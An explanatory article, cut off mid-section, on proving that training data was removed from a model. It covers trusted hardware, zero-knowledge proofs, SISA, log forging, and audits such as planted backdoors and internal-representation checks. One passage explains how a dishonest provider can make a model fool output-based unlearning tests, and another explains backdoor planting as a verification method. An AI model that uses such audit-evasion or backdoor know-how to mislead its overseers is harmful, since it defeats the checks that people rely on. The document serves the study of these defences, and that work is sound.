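# Proving that training data was removed from a model, with trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

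## What does it mean to prove that data was removed from a model?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model after training has finished. Deleting the data from a database is not enough, because the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can retain traces of individual records that attackers can sometimes recover. Most proposed unlearning methods assume that whoever runs them is honest. Verifiable unlearning instead requires the provider, the company that trains the model and receives deletion requests, to give the requester evidence that the deletion happened. This evidence can come from a trusted execution environment or a zero-knowledge proof. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a running program from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of which program is running. A zero-knowledge proof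 is a mathematical certificate that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything about the private inputs.

The photo app Ever shows why a person might want such evidence. Its developer, Everalbum, told some customers who asked about closing their accounts that this would "permanently delete all photos and videos stored on your account", according to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC alleged that the company deleted none of them until at least October 2019. Around the same time, the company was developing face recognition from millions of faces in its users' photos. The scripts that compiled its training sets skipped accounts that users had already deactivated, the FTC's complaint notes, so the models were not trained on people who had already left. But someone who left a month after the company compiled a training set might well have been in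 it, and had only Everalbum's word for what happened to their photos afterwards. The proposed settlement of January 2021 required the company to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed from users' uploads.

Suppose a user asks a provider to remove one record from a trained model, as privacy laws in several countries entitle people to do, and the provider says it has. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this might be false: updating the model takes computation, and the model may get worse without the record. The user can't check by inspecting the model, since training with and without the record can produce the same parameters. The user can reasonably ask instead for evidence that the provider ran an agreed deletion program on the right model and the right data.

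### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training is partly random, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Two honest runs on the same data therefore produce different models, so a user cannot demand one particular model as the correct result of a deletion. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) instead defines unlearning in terms of probability distributions over models. The distribution that results from training with the record and then unlearning it must be identical to the distribution that results from training without the record.

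That is exact unlearning. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) call it approximate unlearning if the distributions are only approximately equal, but they set no threshold for how close the distributions must be. As evidence for the user, Bourtoule and colleagues offer a training algorithm that produces identical distributions if it is implemented correctly, and they assume that the provider is honest. For a user who doubts the provider, this evidence doesn't establish that the algorithm was implemented correctly.

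Eisenhofer and colleagues work with three deletion rules, one exact and two approximate. All three start from the same description of training. For each record $d$, the provider measures the model's error with a loss function, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the other way. Write $\Delta_{e,d}$ for the step that record $d$ causes in epoch $e$, an epoch being one pass through the dataset $D$. After $E$ epochs the parameters are

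$$\theta_m = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{d \in D}\Delta_{e,d}.$$

Retraining starts again from the beginning and leaves out the record $d^*$ that the user wants gone:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{d \in D\setminus\{d^*\}}\Delta_{e,d}.$$

Amnesiac unlearning keeps the trained model and subtracts the steps that the record caused, which the provider must have stored during training:

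$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m - \sum_{e=1}^{E}\Delta_{e,d^*}.$$

These formulas differ, although they look like the same subtraction, because the steps in the retraining formula are new. Each step depends on the parameters' values when the provider computes it, so removing one record changes every later step.

A toy model with a single parameter shows how retraining and amnesiac unlearning can give different results. The parameter starts at 0, and training moves it halfway towards each record. One epoch on the records 4, 8 and 2, in that order, moves it to 2, then 5, then 3.5. The user behind the 8 then asks for deletion. Retraining without the 8 moves the parameter from 0 to 2, and the last record leaves it there because its value is also 2. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the stored step of +3 from 3.5, which gives 0.5. The results differ because amnesiac unlearning removes the 8's own step but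 keeps the last step of −1.5, which happened only because the 8 had moved the parameter to 5.

The remaining rule, optimisation-based unlearning, needs no stored steps. It runs training backwards on the one record, increasing the model's loss on $d^*$ for some chosen number of unlearning epochs $\hat{E}$:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m - \sum_{e=1}^{\hat{E}}\Delta_{e,d^*}, \qquad \Delta_{e,d^*} = -\hat{\eta}\,\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(d^*_x), d^*_y).$$

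Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $d^*_x$ and $d^*_y$ are the record's input and correct answer, $L$ is the loss, and $\hat{\eta}$ is the step size. The formula resembles the amnesiac one, but the provider computes new steps on the current model. In the toy case, with a step size of one half, the first round moves the parameter further from 8, from 3.5 to 1.25, and a second moves it to about −2.1. The rule gives no way to tell when the parameter has reached the value retraining would have produced, so someone has to decide when to stop.

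Real models are trained in much smaller steps, and the gaps may be much smaller too. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), who introduced the amnesiac method in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, make the same point about order. In their example with three minibatches, undoing the second does not give the model that the first and third alone would have produced. They argue that the discrepancy stays small as long as the deletion affects few minibatches, and they recommend some further training when it affects many. Their original version subtracts the update of every whole minibatch in which the record appeared, so the model also loses what it learned from the other records in those minibatches. The formula above, with one step per record, is the special case of minibatches of size one.

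### SISA: retraining only part of the model

Retraining is the easiest rule to defend, but it takes the most computation. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce that computation while keeping removal exact. SISA arranges training in advance so that each record can influence only a part of the model.

Suppose a provider has twelve records. It puts records 1 to 6 in shard A and records 7 to 12 in shard B, and cuts each shard into three slices of two. For shard A, it trains a submodel A1 on records 1 and 2 and saves it. It then trains a copy of A1 on records 1 to 4 and saves the result as A2, and trains a copy of A2 on all six records to get A3. It does the same with shard B, and nothing learned from one shard passes to the other. To answer a query, the provider runs it through A3 and B3 and combines their predictions by majority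 vote or, more sensibly with only two models, by averaging their confidence in each possible answer.

| Submodel | Trained on | After deletion of record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 2 | unchanged |
| A2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | retrain from A1 on 1, 2, 4 |
| A3 | 1 to 6 | retrain from the new A2 on 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| B1, B2, B3 | records 7 to 12, in stages | unchanged |

When the user behind record 3 asks for deletion, the provider discards A2 and A3 and goes back to A1, which was not trained on the record. If the record had been in the last slice, the provider would have discarded only A3, and if it had been in the first, all three of shard A's submodels but none of shard B's. The result is exact because no remaining submodel was trained on the deleted record. The combining step must not learn from the training data, or the provider would have to remove the record's influence from that step too.

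SISA requires the provider to store the saved submodels, and it often lowers accuracy because each submodel is trained on only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers 2.45 times faster, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task with a thousand categories, the speed-up for 39 deletions was only 1.36 times, and the model lost 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its top five predictions). Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points. Slicing also needs a learning method that can resume training from a saved state, so it works with neural networks but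 not with ordinary decision trees.

Researchers still build on SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to delete an entire category of images at once. SISA is attractive for verification because it turns "delete record 3" into a short list of retraining jobs, each with a known starting point and a known set of data.

### Hashes, commitments and hash chains

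Any evidence of removal must identify exactly which model and data it covers, without publishing either. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which turns a long input into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Since there are more possible inputs than outputs, some pairs of different inputs must share a hash. The function is collision-resistant if nobody with realistic computing power can find such a pair, except with negligible probability.

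That is enough to build a commitment. If a provider publishes the hash of its training set, it cannot later pass off a different set as the original, because the hashes will not match. However, the provider can still commit to a false list. A hash also does not always hide the data. If the hashed record is a single yes or no, anyone can hash both answers and see which one matches. Eisenhofer and colleagues note in the 2022 version of their paper that hashes keep the data private only when there are too many possible inputs to guess through and the hash function's outputs look random.

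A hash chain extends the idea to a list that grows. Let $h_1, h_2, h_3$ be the hashes of three entries and let $c_0$ be a fixed starting value. The provider computes

$$c_1 = H(c_0, h_1), \quad c_2 = H(c_1, h_2), \quad c_3 = H(c_2, h_3)$$

and publishes only the latest value. Someone who remembers $c_2$ and receives $h_3$ can compute $c_3$ and confirm that the provider added one entry and changed nothing earlier. Altering $h_1$ would alter every value after it. The chain also allows a check on a single entry. To show that the second entry is on the list, the provider hands over $c_1$ and $h_3$. The person who holds that entry hashes it, recomputes $c_2$ and $c_3$, and compares the result with the published value.

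### Turning a program into equations

Commitments fix the data and the model, but they don't show that the model was trained on that data. A zero-knowledge proof can show this. In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues describe a prover and a verifier who agree on a function that returns true or false and takes both public and private inputs. For unlearning, the public inputs might be the hashes of a dataset and a model, and the private inputs the dataset and the model. The function would return true if the private inputs match the hashes and training on that dataset produces that model. The proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows private inputs for which the function returns true. A proof system is sound if nobody can produce a valid proof without knowing such inputs. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing else about them.

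A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof of this kind that takes less work to check than rerunning the computation and that the prover can produce without interacting with the verifier. SNARKs don't have to be zero-knowledge, though most are. They are called "arguments" because soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Some also need a trusted setup, in which someone must honestly generate public parameters once.

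These proof systems do not operate on program code. They operate on constraints, elementary equations each stating that one sum of values, multiplied by another, equals a third. Somebody, usually with the help of a compiler, has to translate the program first. One training step is small enough to translate by hand. Let a model predict $p = w \cdot x$ from an input $x$, with a single weight $w = 10$. The training record has the input $x = 2$ and the correct answer $y = 14$. The model predicts 20, which is 6 too high. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of one quarter, the new weight is

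$$w' = w - \tfrac{1}{4}(p - y)\,x = 10 - 3 = 7.$$

Two constraints capture the whole step:

$$w \cdot x = p, \qquad (p - y)\cdot x = 4\,(w - w').$$

With the honest values, the equations are $10 \cdot 2 = 20$ and $6 \cdot 2 = 4 \cdot 3$. A provider that skipped the update and reported the old weight would need $6 \cdot 2$ to equal $4 \cdot 0$. But an unchanged weight satisfies both equations when $x = 0$, so the system also needs constraints that compute the hashes of $x$, $y$ and $w$ and compare them with the published commitments. In the standard notation, the prover lists all the values in one column $z$, and three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ form the sums for each equation. The complete system is then $(A z)\circ(B z) = C z$, where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrices describe the program and are public, while much of $z$ stays private.

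Larger programs are harder to turn into constraints. Constraints have no loops, so the compiler writes out every repetition. Three passes over a hundred records, one at a time, become three hundred copies of the training step. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system that wraps around at a large prime, so Eisenhofer and colleagues convert decimal fractions to numbers of fixed precision. They also replace the sigmoid, a curved function common in neural networks, with a cubic polynomial. They use a hash function designed for proof systems instead of an everyday one because operations on individual bits may need an equation per bit. The provider therefore proves a slightly altered version of ordinary training, which the user has to accept as the agreed computation.

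### Letting the processor vouch for the program

Trusted hardware lets the provider leave the program largely unchanged. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reserves an isolated region of the machine, called an enclave in Intel's SGX. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The design is meant to keep out everything else on the machine, including the operating system, as well as the computer's owners. Keeping out the owners matters most for unlearning, because the provider owns the computer.

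Isolation alone would not help a user on the other side of the internet, who cannot see what is in the enclave. Remote attestation deals with that. When the enclave starts, the processor takes a measurement of it, in effect a hash of its code and initial configuration. The running program can then ask for a signed report containing the measurement together with a message of the program's choosing, for instance the hash of a newly retrained model. The processor signs with a key bound to that particular device, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the key. (RAND also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness or accuracy, which is a much broader idea.)

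The user, or an auditor acting for users, must check that the signature traces back to a genuine device from a manufacturer they trust, that the measurement matches a program they have examined, and that this program does what the provider promised. If these checks pass, they know that a TEE started with this code and that the code had the processor sign this message. They learn this without seeing the training data or repeating any of the work.

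### Two things to trust

"Proof" is a generous word for either kind of evidence, and Russinovich and colleagues concede that "argument" or "evidence" might be more accurate. Both rely on cryptography to some extent, since an attestation is a digital signature. Both also depend on someone reading the program, because a SNARK or an enclave will certify the computation even if the agreed deletion code contains a mistake.

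An attestation and a zero-knowledge proof can each pass every check and still be false, but for different reasons. An attestation can be false because of a problem in the hardware's design, manufacture, or supply chain, or because someone with physical access tampered with the hardware or spied on it. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a cosmic ray that flips one bit in the processor during the computation. If the fault goes undetected, a TEE may sign a wrong result with a valid signature. If the same fault occurs while a prover is making a zero-knowledge proof, the proof will fail to verify. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and on an honest setup where the system needs one, but not on the prover's machine working properly or on any chip maker's honesty. However, zero-knowledge proofs take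 more computation, because the provider has to do cryptographic work for every step of the program, while code in an enclave runs at close to the processor's normal speed.

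## Why is it not enough to test the model?

Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs both require the provider to prepare its training system in advance. It would be easier to leave that system alone and test the model for traces of the record after the deletion. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) sorts the many proposed tests into behavioural checks, which are based on the model's responses to inputs, and parametric checks, which are based on its parameters or the provider's records of training. According to the paper, the behavioural checks mostly take little computation and often require only the ability to query the model, but none offers a formal guarantee.

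### Checks that need no cryptography

Users can test whether a provider removed their data if they marked it before uploading it. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), the user adds a secret pattern, such as four particular pixels, to some of their photos and gives those photos one fixed label, usually a wrong one. A model trained on them acquires a backdoor, meaning that it tends to answer with the planted label whenever the pattern appears and behaves normally otherwise. After requesting deletion, the user sends the model new images with the pattern. If the provider retrained without the user's photos, the pattern should have almost no effect.

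Sommer and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, with 5% of users planting backdoors in half of their images. The planted label came back for 95.67% of queries when the model had trained on the user's images and for 7.75% when it had not. Out of 30 queries, that is about 29 hits against about 2. Suppose the user accuses the provider at nine hits or more. With $q = 0.0775$, the chance of accusing an honest provider is

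$$\sum_{k=9}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{30-k} \approx 0.0003,$$

and the chance of missing a provider that kept the data is about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. When the provider ran a standard defence against backdoors, the hit rate for kept data fell to 75.90%, which still left only about a one-in-seven-million chance of a miss.

These numbers are impressive, but they hold only under certain conditions. The user has to plant a backdoor in their data before uploading it, and needs enough data for the backdoor to work. They also have to query anonymously, because a provider that knew who was asking could answer that user from a different model. The result covers only the model that the provider exposes, not any other copy it has stored. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) drops the assumption of anonymity and considers a provider that knows who asked for which deletion and wants to pass the check with less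 work than deleting would take. Its proposed test therefore plants pairs of examples, so that deleting one changes the model's answer on the other.

Membership inference needs no such preparation. It is an attack that guesses, usually from the model's answers, whether a record was in the training set. After an honest deletion, the record should look like one the model never saw. The guess is less reliable than a backdoor test because nobody altered the record to make it stand out. Sommer and colleagues add that the user may need extra data and nearly as much computing power as the provider. Xue and colleagues note that these tests work best on unusual records and tend to miss failed deletions of ordinary ones.

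The simplest check compares the model's outputs or parameters before and after the deletion. This makes sense for a whole category of data, such as every photo of one person, because the provider's face recogniser should no longer be able to identify them. It is much less informative for a single record, since a model trained without one particular photo of a cat will usually still recognise the cat. Changed parameters are also weak evidence of deletion, because any further training changes them. Xue and colleagues also cite work in which a model passes one criterion for successful unlearning and fails another, so a provider could publish whichever result suits it.

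Replaying the training log is the most demanding of these checks, and the only one that looks at the procedure. It builds on proof of learning, a method for showing that somebody did the work of training a model. The provider saves the parameters $\theta_t$ at successive steps, together with the minibatch $B_t$ (the small group of records) behind each update and the settings of the update rule $g$. An auditor repeats the steps and compares the results. For a deletion of record $d^*$, the log must satisfy two conditions at every step:

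$$\lVert \theta_t - g(\theta_{t-1}, B_t)\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad d^* \notin B_t.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small rounding differences between hardware. If the provider were honest, this log would document the whole retraining, and the auditor could see that the record was not used.

### The argument from forging

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither the final parameters nor such a log can prove a deletion. The paper criticizes the common definition of unlearning in terms of parameters.

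1. By that definition, a model has unlearned a record if training without the record could have produced its parameters.
2. Training without a record can produce the same parameters as training with it, or nearly the same.
3. Where this happens, the provider's original model, which did train on the record, already meets the definition.
4. The provider can then claim to have unlearned the record without touching the model.

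They conclude that "unlearned" describes what the provider did, and cannot describe the parameters it ended up with.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The one-parameter model from the previous section shows why this premise is plausible. Suppose the parameter now moves halfway towards the average of a minibatch. Starting from 0, the records 8 and 2 move it to 2.5, and so do the records 4 and 6. A log that lists 4 and 6 is therefore arithmetically correct even if the provider used 8 and 2.

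Real updates have thousands or millions of components, so exact coincidences like this are harder to find. Thudi and colleagues instead use the fact that averages settle down. Let $\mu$ be the average result of an update from the current parameters, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the result when the update uses a single random record, and $b$ the size of the minibatch. Then

$$\Pr\big[\lVert g(\theta,B)-\mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

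With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 1 for minibatches of 100 records, which makes it useless, but 0.01 for minibatches of 10,000. Two large minibatches from the same source will therefore usually give updates within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and so within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, even if they have no record in common. Forging means obtaining nearly the same updates from data that excludes the record.

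The resulting theorem applies when the provider can choose the minibatch size and draw as many fresh records as it likes from the same source. Under those conditions, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger finite dataset that an entirely separate dataset can forge. Thudi and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with LeNet-5, a small image network. They took individual updates that had used a given record and searched for substitute minibatches without it. With minibatches of 1,000, the substitutes reproduced the updates to within about $10^{-6}$.

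This defeats the replayed log because proof of learning was designed to catch a different cheat, a thief who steals a finished model. The thief has no log and would have to invent an entire plausible training history. A provider that wants to avoid a deletion already has a genuine history and needs to alter only the steps that involve the record.

### Does this rule out all evidence?

The argument rules out using the parameters alone to prove conclusively that data was deleted. Some tests may still be useful, and parts of the argument are weaker than its conclusion suggests.

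The theorem proves that forgeable datasets exist, but not that a particular provider's dataset is one of them. Thudi and colleagues concede that they have not shown what such datasets look like. The experiment is also narrower than the second premise. An auditor starts each check from a saved checkpoint, so small errors never add up, whereas training on the substitute minibatches from the start might lead to a noticeably different model. The experiment suggests that a false log can pass inspection at realistic tolerances. That is a serious problem for the auditor, but it does not show that the same model could have arisen without the record. An auditor who could reproduce every step bit for bit would need no tolerance, and the theorem's assumptions exclude that case. Thudi and colleagues accept that stricter replay might catch their method, though they expect an arms race to follow.

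Forging works through averaging, so it should be easiest when a single record hardly affects the update. But if the record made so little difference, perhaps there was little to remove. That might satisfy someone worried about leaks from the model, but not someone who objects to the provider using their photo at all.

A failed test for a planted backdoor can still be very strong evidence that the provider kept the user's data. Nobody would expect an honest retraining without the user's photos to produce a model that answers 29 of 30 secret patterns with the planted label, although some dataset might conceivably do so. A passed test is much weaker evidence that the data was removed, because the provider might have found some other way to pass.

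*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also holds that auditors generally cannot check definitions of unlearning based on comparison with a retrained model. It replaces the comparison with a condition of statistical independence that auditors can test on the model's outputs. The condition is reasonable, but it only concerns what the outputs reveal, and an auditor who tests it still has to trust that the provider's answers come from the model in the ordinary way.

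### Deceiving the tests, and looking inside the model

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can make a model give suitable answers about the records it was asked to delete while leaving the network's internal processing of them unchanged. The paper tested this deception against three output-based checks: accuracy on those records, a membership inference test called LiRA, and TAPE, which compares predictions before and after the claimed deletion. On average, the checks accepted 97.0% of deceptive submissions when the request covered a whole category or person, and 97.7% when it covered individual records.

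Those rates look even worse beside the rates for honest providers. The table gives the results for requests to delete individual records from CIFAR-10.

| Check | Accepts honest retraining | Accepts deception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| LiRA | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| TAPE | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| TruVRF (gradients) | 91.8% | 21.6% |
| RUV (internal representations) | 96.1% | 0.1% |

The deceptive provider passed each of the first three checks more often than the honest one, so a pass was, if anything, slight evidence of cheating. A better statistic would not solve this, because Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between the two acceptance rates can never exceed the statistical distance between the deceptive service's answers and those of a genuinely unlearned model. If the answers follow the same distribution, no calculation on them can tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues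 did not try their deception on planted backdoors, which are harder for the provider to counter because it doesn't know the pattern. But Xue and colleagues warn that providers can suppress planted signals or filter out suspicious queries.

Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, RUV, which uses the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an answer. The auditor runs the original and the updated model on the deleted records and measures four things: which units are active, how far the internal representation of each record has moved, whether the same examples are still its nearest neighbours, and how well it still fits among examples of its class. Any update can shift these values, so the auditor repeats the measurements on comparable records that the provider was allowed to keep. The auditor then randomly reshuffles which records count as deleted to see how large a difference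 between the two groups chance would produce. The auditor accepts the deletion only if at least two of the four differences are larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV with the image networks ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories) and ResNet-50 on FaceScrub (faces). Across six deletion methods, including full retraining, SISA and amnesiac unlearning, RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine deletions of a category or person and rejected 99.5% of deceptive ones. For individual records, it accepted 94.9% of genuine deletions and rejected 99.8% of deceptive ones. Across seven network designs on CIFAR-10, including a transformer, RUV's accuracy ranged from 96.3% to 99.4% for categories and from 91.1% to 96.0% for individual records.

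This is much better evidence than the outputs provide, but it is weaker for a user with one photo in the training set. The main tests on individual records deleted 10% of the records at once, which changes the model much more than one person's request would. RUV also accepted 84.2% of the category deletions and 64.7% of the record deletions on CIFAR-10 when the provider had carried out only three quarters of the request. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes would not be worthwhile, because the obvious way to do it is to carry out the real deletion first and then imitate the result. That should deter a provider that wants to save computation, but it is less likely to deter one that is willing to do the extra work to keep what the model learned from the data.

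RUV also requires both models, the deleted records, and software that reports the internal values faithfully. Zhou and colleagues assume that the software does this. They leave open whether the provider deploys the model it submitted, so a provider could pass the audit with one model and serve customers with another.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the deletion procedure must really remove a record's effect, and that the provider must supply evidence that it ran this procedure correctly. They suggest using verifiable computation to provide that evidence, but warn that a provider might still run a verified computation on substitute data. Eisenhofer and colleagues build on this suggestion and add that proving the deletion step alone is not enough. The provider must also prove how it trained the model from which it claims to have removed the record.

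## What exactly must the provider prove?

Even if the provider proves that it ran the agreed deletion program on some model, the user still doesn't know whether that model had ever learned from their record, whether the provider will put the record back the next time it trains, or whether the answers they get come from the new model. Two groups wrote formal definitions in 2022 to settle doubts like these. The definition by Eisenhofer and colleagues covers any number of updates to a model but not its predictions, which Weng and colleagues include in a definition limited to a single deletion.

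### Agreeing on the procedure

Both definitions follow Thudi and colleagues in judging the procedure and not the parameters, so they start from an agreement about algorithms. For Eisenhofer and colleagues, the provider and the users agree on three functions before any training takes place:

- $f_I$ takes some public settings and returns a starting model, together with a state that holds whatever the other functions will need.
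- $f_T$ takes the state and a set of new records, and returns a new state and a newly trained model.
- $f_U$ takes the state and a set of records to delete, and returns a new state and a model without them.

The state's contents depend on the deletion rule. For retraining, the state is the training data, and for amnesiac unlearning, it is the current model and the stored steps. All three functions must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same model. Training still needs random numbers, so the settings include a seed that a generator uses to compute them.

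*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) gives a general reason to fix the training function along with the deletion function. It considers post hoc methods, which edit a finished model without reference to how it was trained. If such a method has a security proof that holds for every training algorithm, it can do no better than retraining. It would work just as well on a model with every parameter set to zero, so it makes no real use of the trained one. Post hoc methods may still work in practice, but any proof that they beat retraining has to depend on the training algorithm.

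The mathematics doesn't prevent the two sides from agreeing on a useless procedure. If $f_U$ returned the model unchanged, the provider could produce a valid proof of every deletion without removing any data. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare the agreement to the start of an encrypted web connection, when the browser and the website choose their encryption methods and a weak choice undermines the security of the connection. Somebody has to judge whether the functions are suitable for the application.

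### Two lists and three kinds of proof

The protocol then runs in iterations. In each one, the provider collects requests and either trains on a batch of new records or deletes a batch of old ones. It keeps a list $D_i$ of the records in the training set after iteration $i$, and a list $U_i$ of every record it has deleted so far. At the end of each iteration, it publishes a new commitment to the model and the data.

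The one-parameter model from earlier, whose parameter moves halfway towards each record, shows how the lists change. The provider deletes the record 8 by retraining, and later trains the resulting model on a new record, 6.

| Iteration | Event | Training list | Deleted list | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | initialise | empty | empty | 0 |
| 1 | train on 4, 8, 2 | 4, 8, 2 | empty | 3.5 |
| 2 | delete 8 | 4, 2 | 8 | 2 |
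| 3 | train on 6 | 4, 2, 6 | 8 | 4 |

At iteration 0, the provider proves that it started from the agreed parameters and an empty training set. In iterations 1 and 3 it owes the users a proof of training. This has to establish that the new model came from applying $f_T$ to the committed state and the new records, that no record is on both lists, and that the deleted list has not changed:

$$D_i \cap U_i = \varnothing, \qquad U_i = U_{i-1}.$$

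In iteration 2, the provider must prove unlearning by showing that it applied $f_U$, that the lists still have no record in common, and that every record on the old deleted list is also on the new one. This proof is the same for everybody and doesn't reveal which records the provider deleted, so each person who asked for a deletion also receives a non-membership proof, which shows that their record is absent from the training set behind the new commitment.

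The deleted list can only grow, so the provider cannot quietly take a record off it and train on the record again. Nor can a user who changes their mind restore the same record to the training data. Eisenhofer and colleagues' informal requirements allow this if the user explicitly asks, but their formal rules include no way to do it.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps deleted records out by a different method. The provider commits to the dataset once and attaches a bit to each record, 1 for keep and 0 for delete. In every later round it must combine the old bits with the new ones using a logical AND, so a 0 can never turn back into a 1. If the records are 4, 8 and 2, deleting 8 gives the bits 1, 0, 1. If the provider tries 1, 1, 1 in the next round, the result is still 1, 0, 1. The dataset is fixed at the start, so there is no equivalent of iteration 3. This is a serious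 restriction for a service that keeps collecting data, but Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage, because a provider that can keep changing its lists may find ways to add unauthorised data.

With approximate deletion, a record can be absent from the training set and still influence the model. If the provider had used amnesiac unlearning at iteration 2, the training list would still contain 4 and 2, but the parameter would be 0.5 instead of 2. Eisenhofer and colleagues call this list a conceptual dataset. The non-membership proof shows only that the record is not on the list. How much of the record's influence remains in the model depends on $f_U$.

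### Why prove every update?

A single proof at the moment of deletion would leave the provider free to cheat before and after the deletion, although it would be much simpler to ask for.

Suppose the agreed rule is amnesiac unlearning, and the provider never had to prove how it trained the model. The true stored step for the 8 is +3, but the provider presents a stored step of 0, subtracts it from 3.5, and proves that it subtracted correctly, which leaves the model unchanged. SISA has a similar weakness. In the twelve-record example, the provider deletes record 3 by retraining A2 and A3 from submodel A1. If the provider had secretly trained A1 on record 3 as well, it could do this retraining correctly and produce a valid proof, and the record would still influence the result.

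The history matters less with full retraining, because the provider starts again from the initial parameters and the new proof covers everything that went into the new model. It also matters less where users already trust the initial training. Eisenhofer and colleagues give the example of a biomedical study that collects its data once and afterwards only removes people's data. Proving the deletions might be enough in that case.

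After the deletion, the provider can train on the record again. It might prove in iteration 2 that it removed the 8, wait for another user to contribute a 6, and then train on both in iteration 3. The proof from iteration 2 doesn't cover iteration 3, so somebody has to check every later update too, including the many that have nothing to do with the user's request.

This is a lot to ask of a person who wanted to leave the service. Eisenhofer and colleagues say it is enough for a majority of honest users to verify the updates, so a user can stop after confirming their own deletion. Someone does have to check the proofs, but it isn't obvious that a majority must, since anyone can check them and a single honest user could show a bad one to all the others. Alternatively, a trusted auditor could check for everyone. Users would also need a way to report an invalid proof and have the provider penalised.

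### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should have almost no chance of winning. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' game, the attacker plays the provider and chooses which records to add and delete. It receives the public parameters and is limited to a realistic amount of computation. It must output a commitment and a proof for every iteration from 0 to $\ell$. It also names one record $d$ belonging to a user $u$ and supplies a proof of non-membership for $d$ at some iteration $k$.

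The provider wins if every one of these proofs passes verification and yet

$$(u,d) \in D_{k-1}\setminus D_k, \qquad (u,d) \in D_\ell, \qquad k < \ell.$$

The provider wins if it removes the record at step $k$, convinces the user of this, and adds the record back to the training set at a later step. A protocol is secure if every efficient provider's chance of winning is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the security parameter grows. The security parameter is roughly the length of the cryptographic keys and hashes.

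In the example, a provider that put the 8 back at iteration 3 would have a training list of 4, 2, 8 and a deleted list of 8. To win, it would need a valid proof that the two lists share no records.

The winning condition is hard to state because it refers to the datasets $D_0, \dots, D_\ell$, but the provider hands over only short commitments to them. If a commitment is a hash, many datasets may share it, including some that contain the deleted record. The condition must concern the dataset the provider knows and used, but a cheating provider has no reason to identify it truthfully.

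The definition therefore uses an extractor, a second algorithm that runs alongside the provider's with the same inputs and random choices, and outputs the datasets. The game checks these datasets against the published commitments and then looks for the deleted record in them. If a provider can produce valid proofs, the extractor should be able to recover the data the provider used, so the provider cannot have made up the proofs without any data behind them. The extractor is used only in the security proof and is never run in a real service.

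As written, the definition has a technical gap. It requires only that, for each provider, some extractor exists with which the provider almost never wins. An extractor that always returns empty datasets would meet this requirement for any protocol, because no deleted record could appear in them. The definition is clearly meant to require an extractor that recovers the real datasets, and Eisenhofer and colleagues use such an extractor in the security proof for their own protocol.

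The winning condition also concerns only the lists, not the model, so a protocol that checked the bookkeeping and ignored the training could satisfy it. A separate requirement connects the lists to the model, namely that each proof of training or unlearning must show that the provider ran $f_T$ or $f_U$. Anyone who builds a different protocol on this definition would have to make sure that its proofs show this.

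### Tying the answers to the new model

An accurate record of updates doesn't help the user if the provider answers their queries with an older copy of the model. The RUV audit doesn't rule this out either.

Weng and colleagues designed their definition to address this risk. The data owner uploads a dataset $D$ and agrees with the provider on a starting model $M_0$, a learning algorithm $F$ and a prediction algorithm $G$. The provider trains a model $M_1$ and publishes its hash. The owner then sends a test input $t$ and receives a prediction $p$ with a proof. After a deletion request for record $d_u$, the provider produces a model $M_2$ and publishes its hash, and the owner tests the service again with a new input $t'$. Three properties have to hold.

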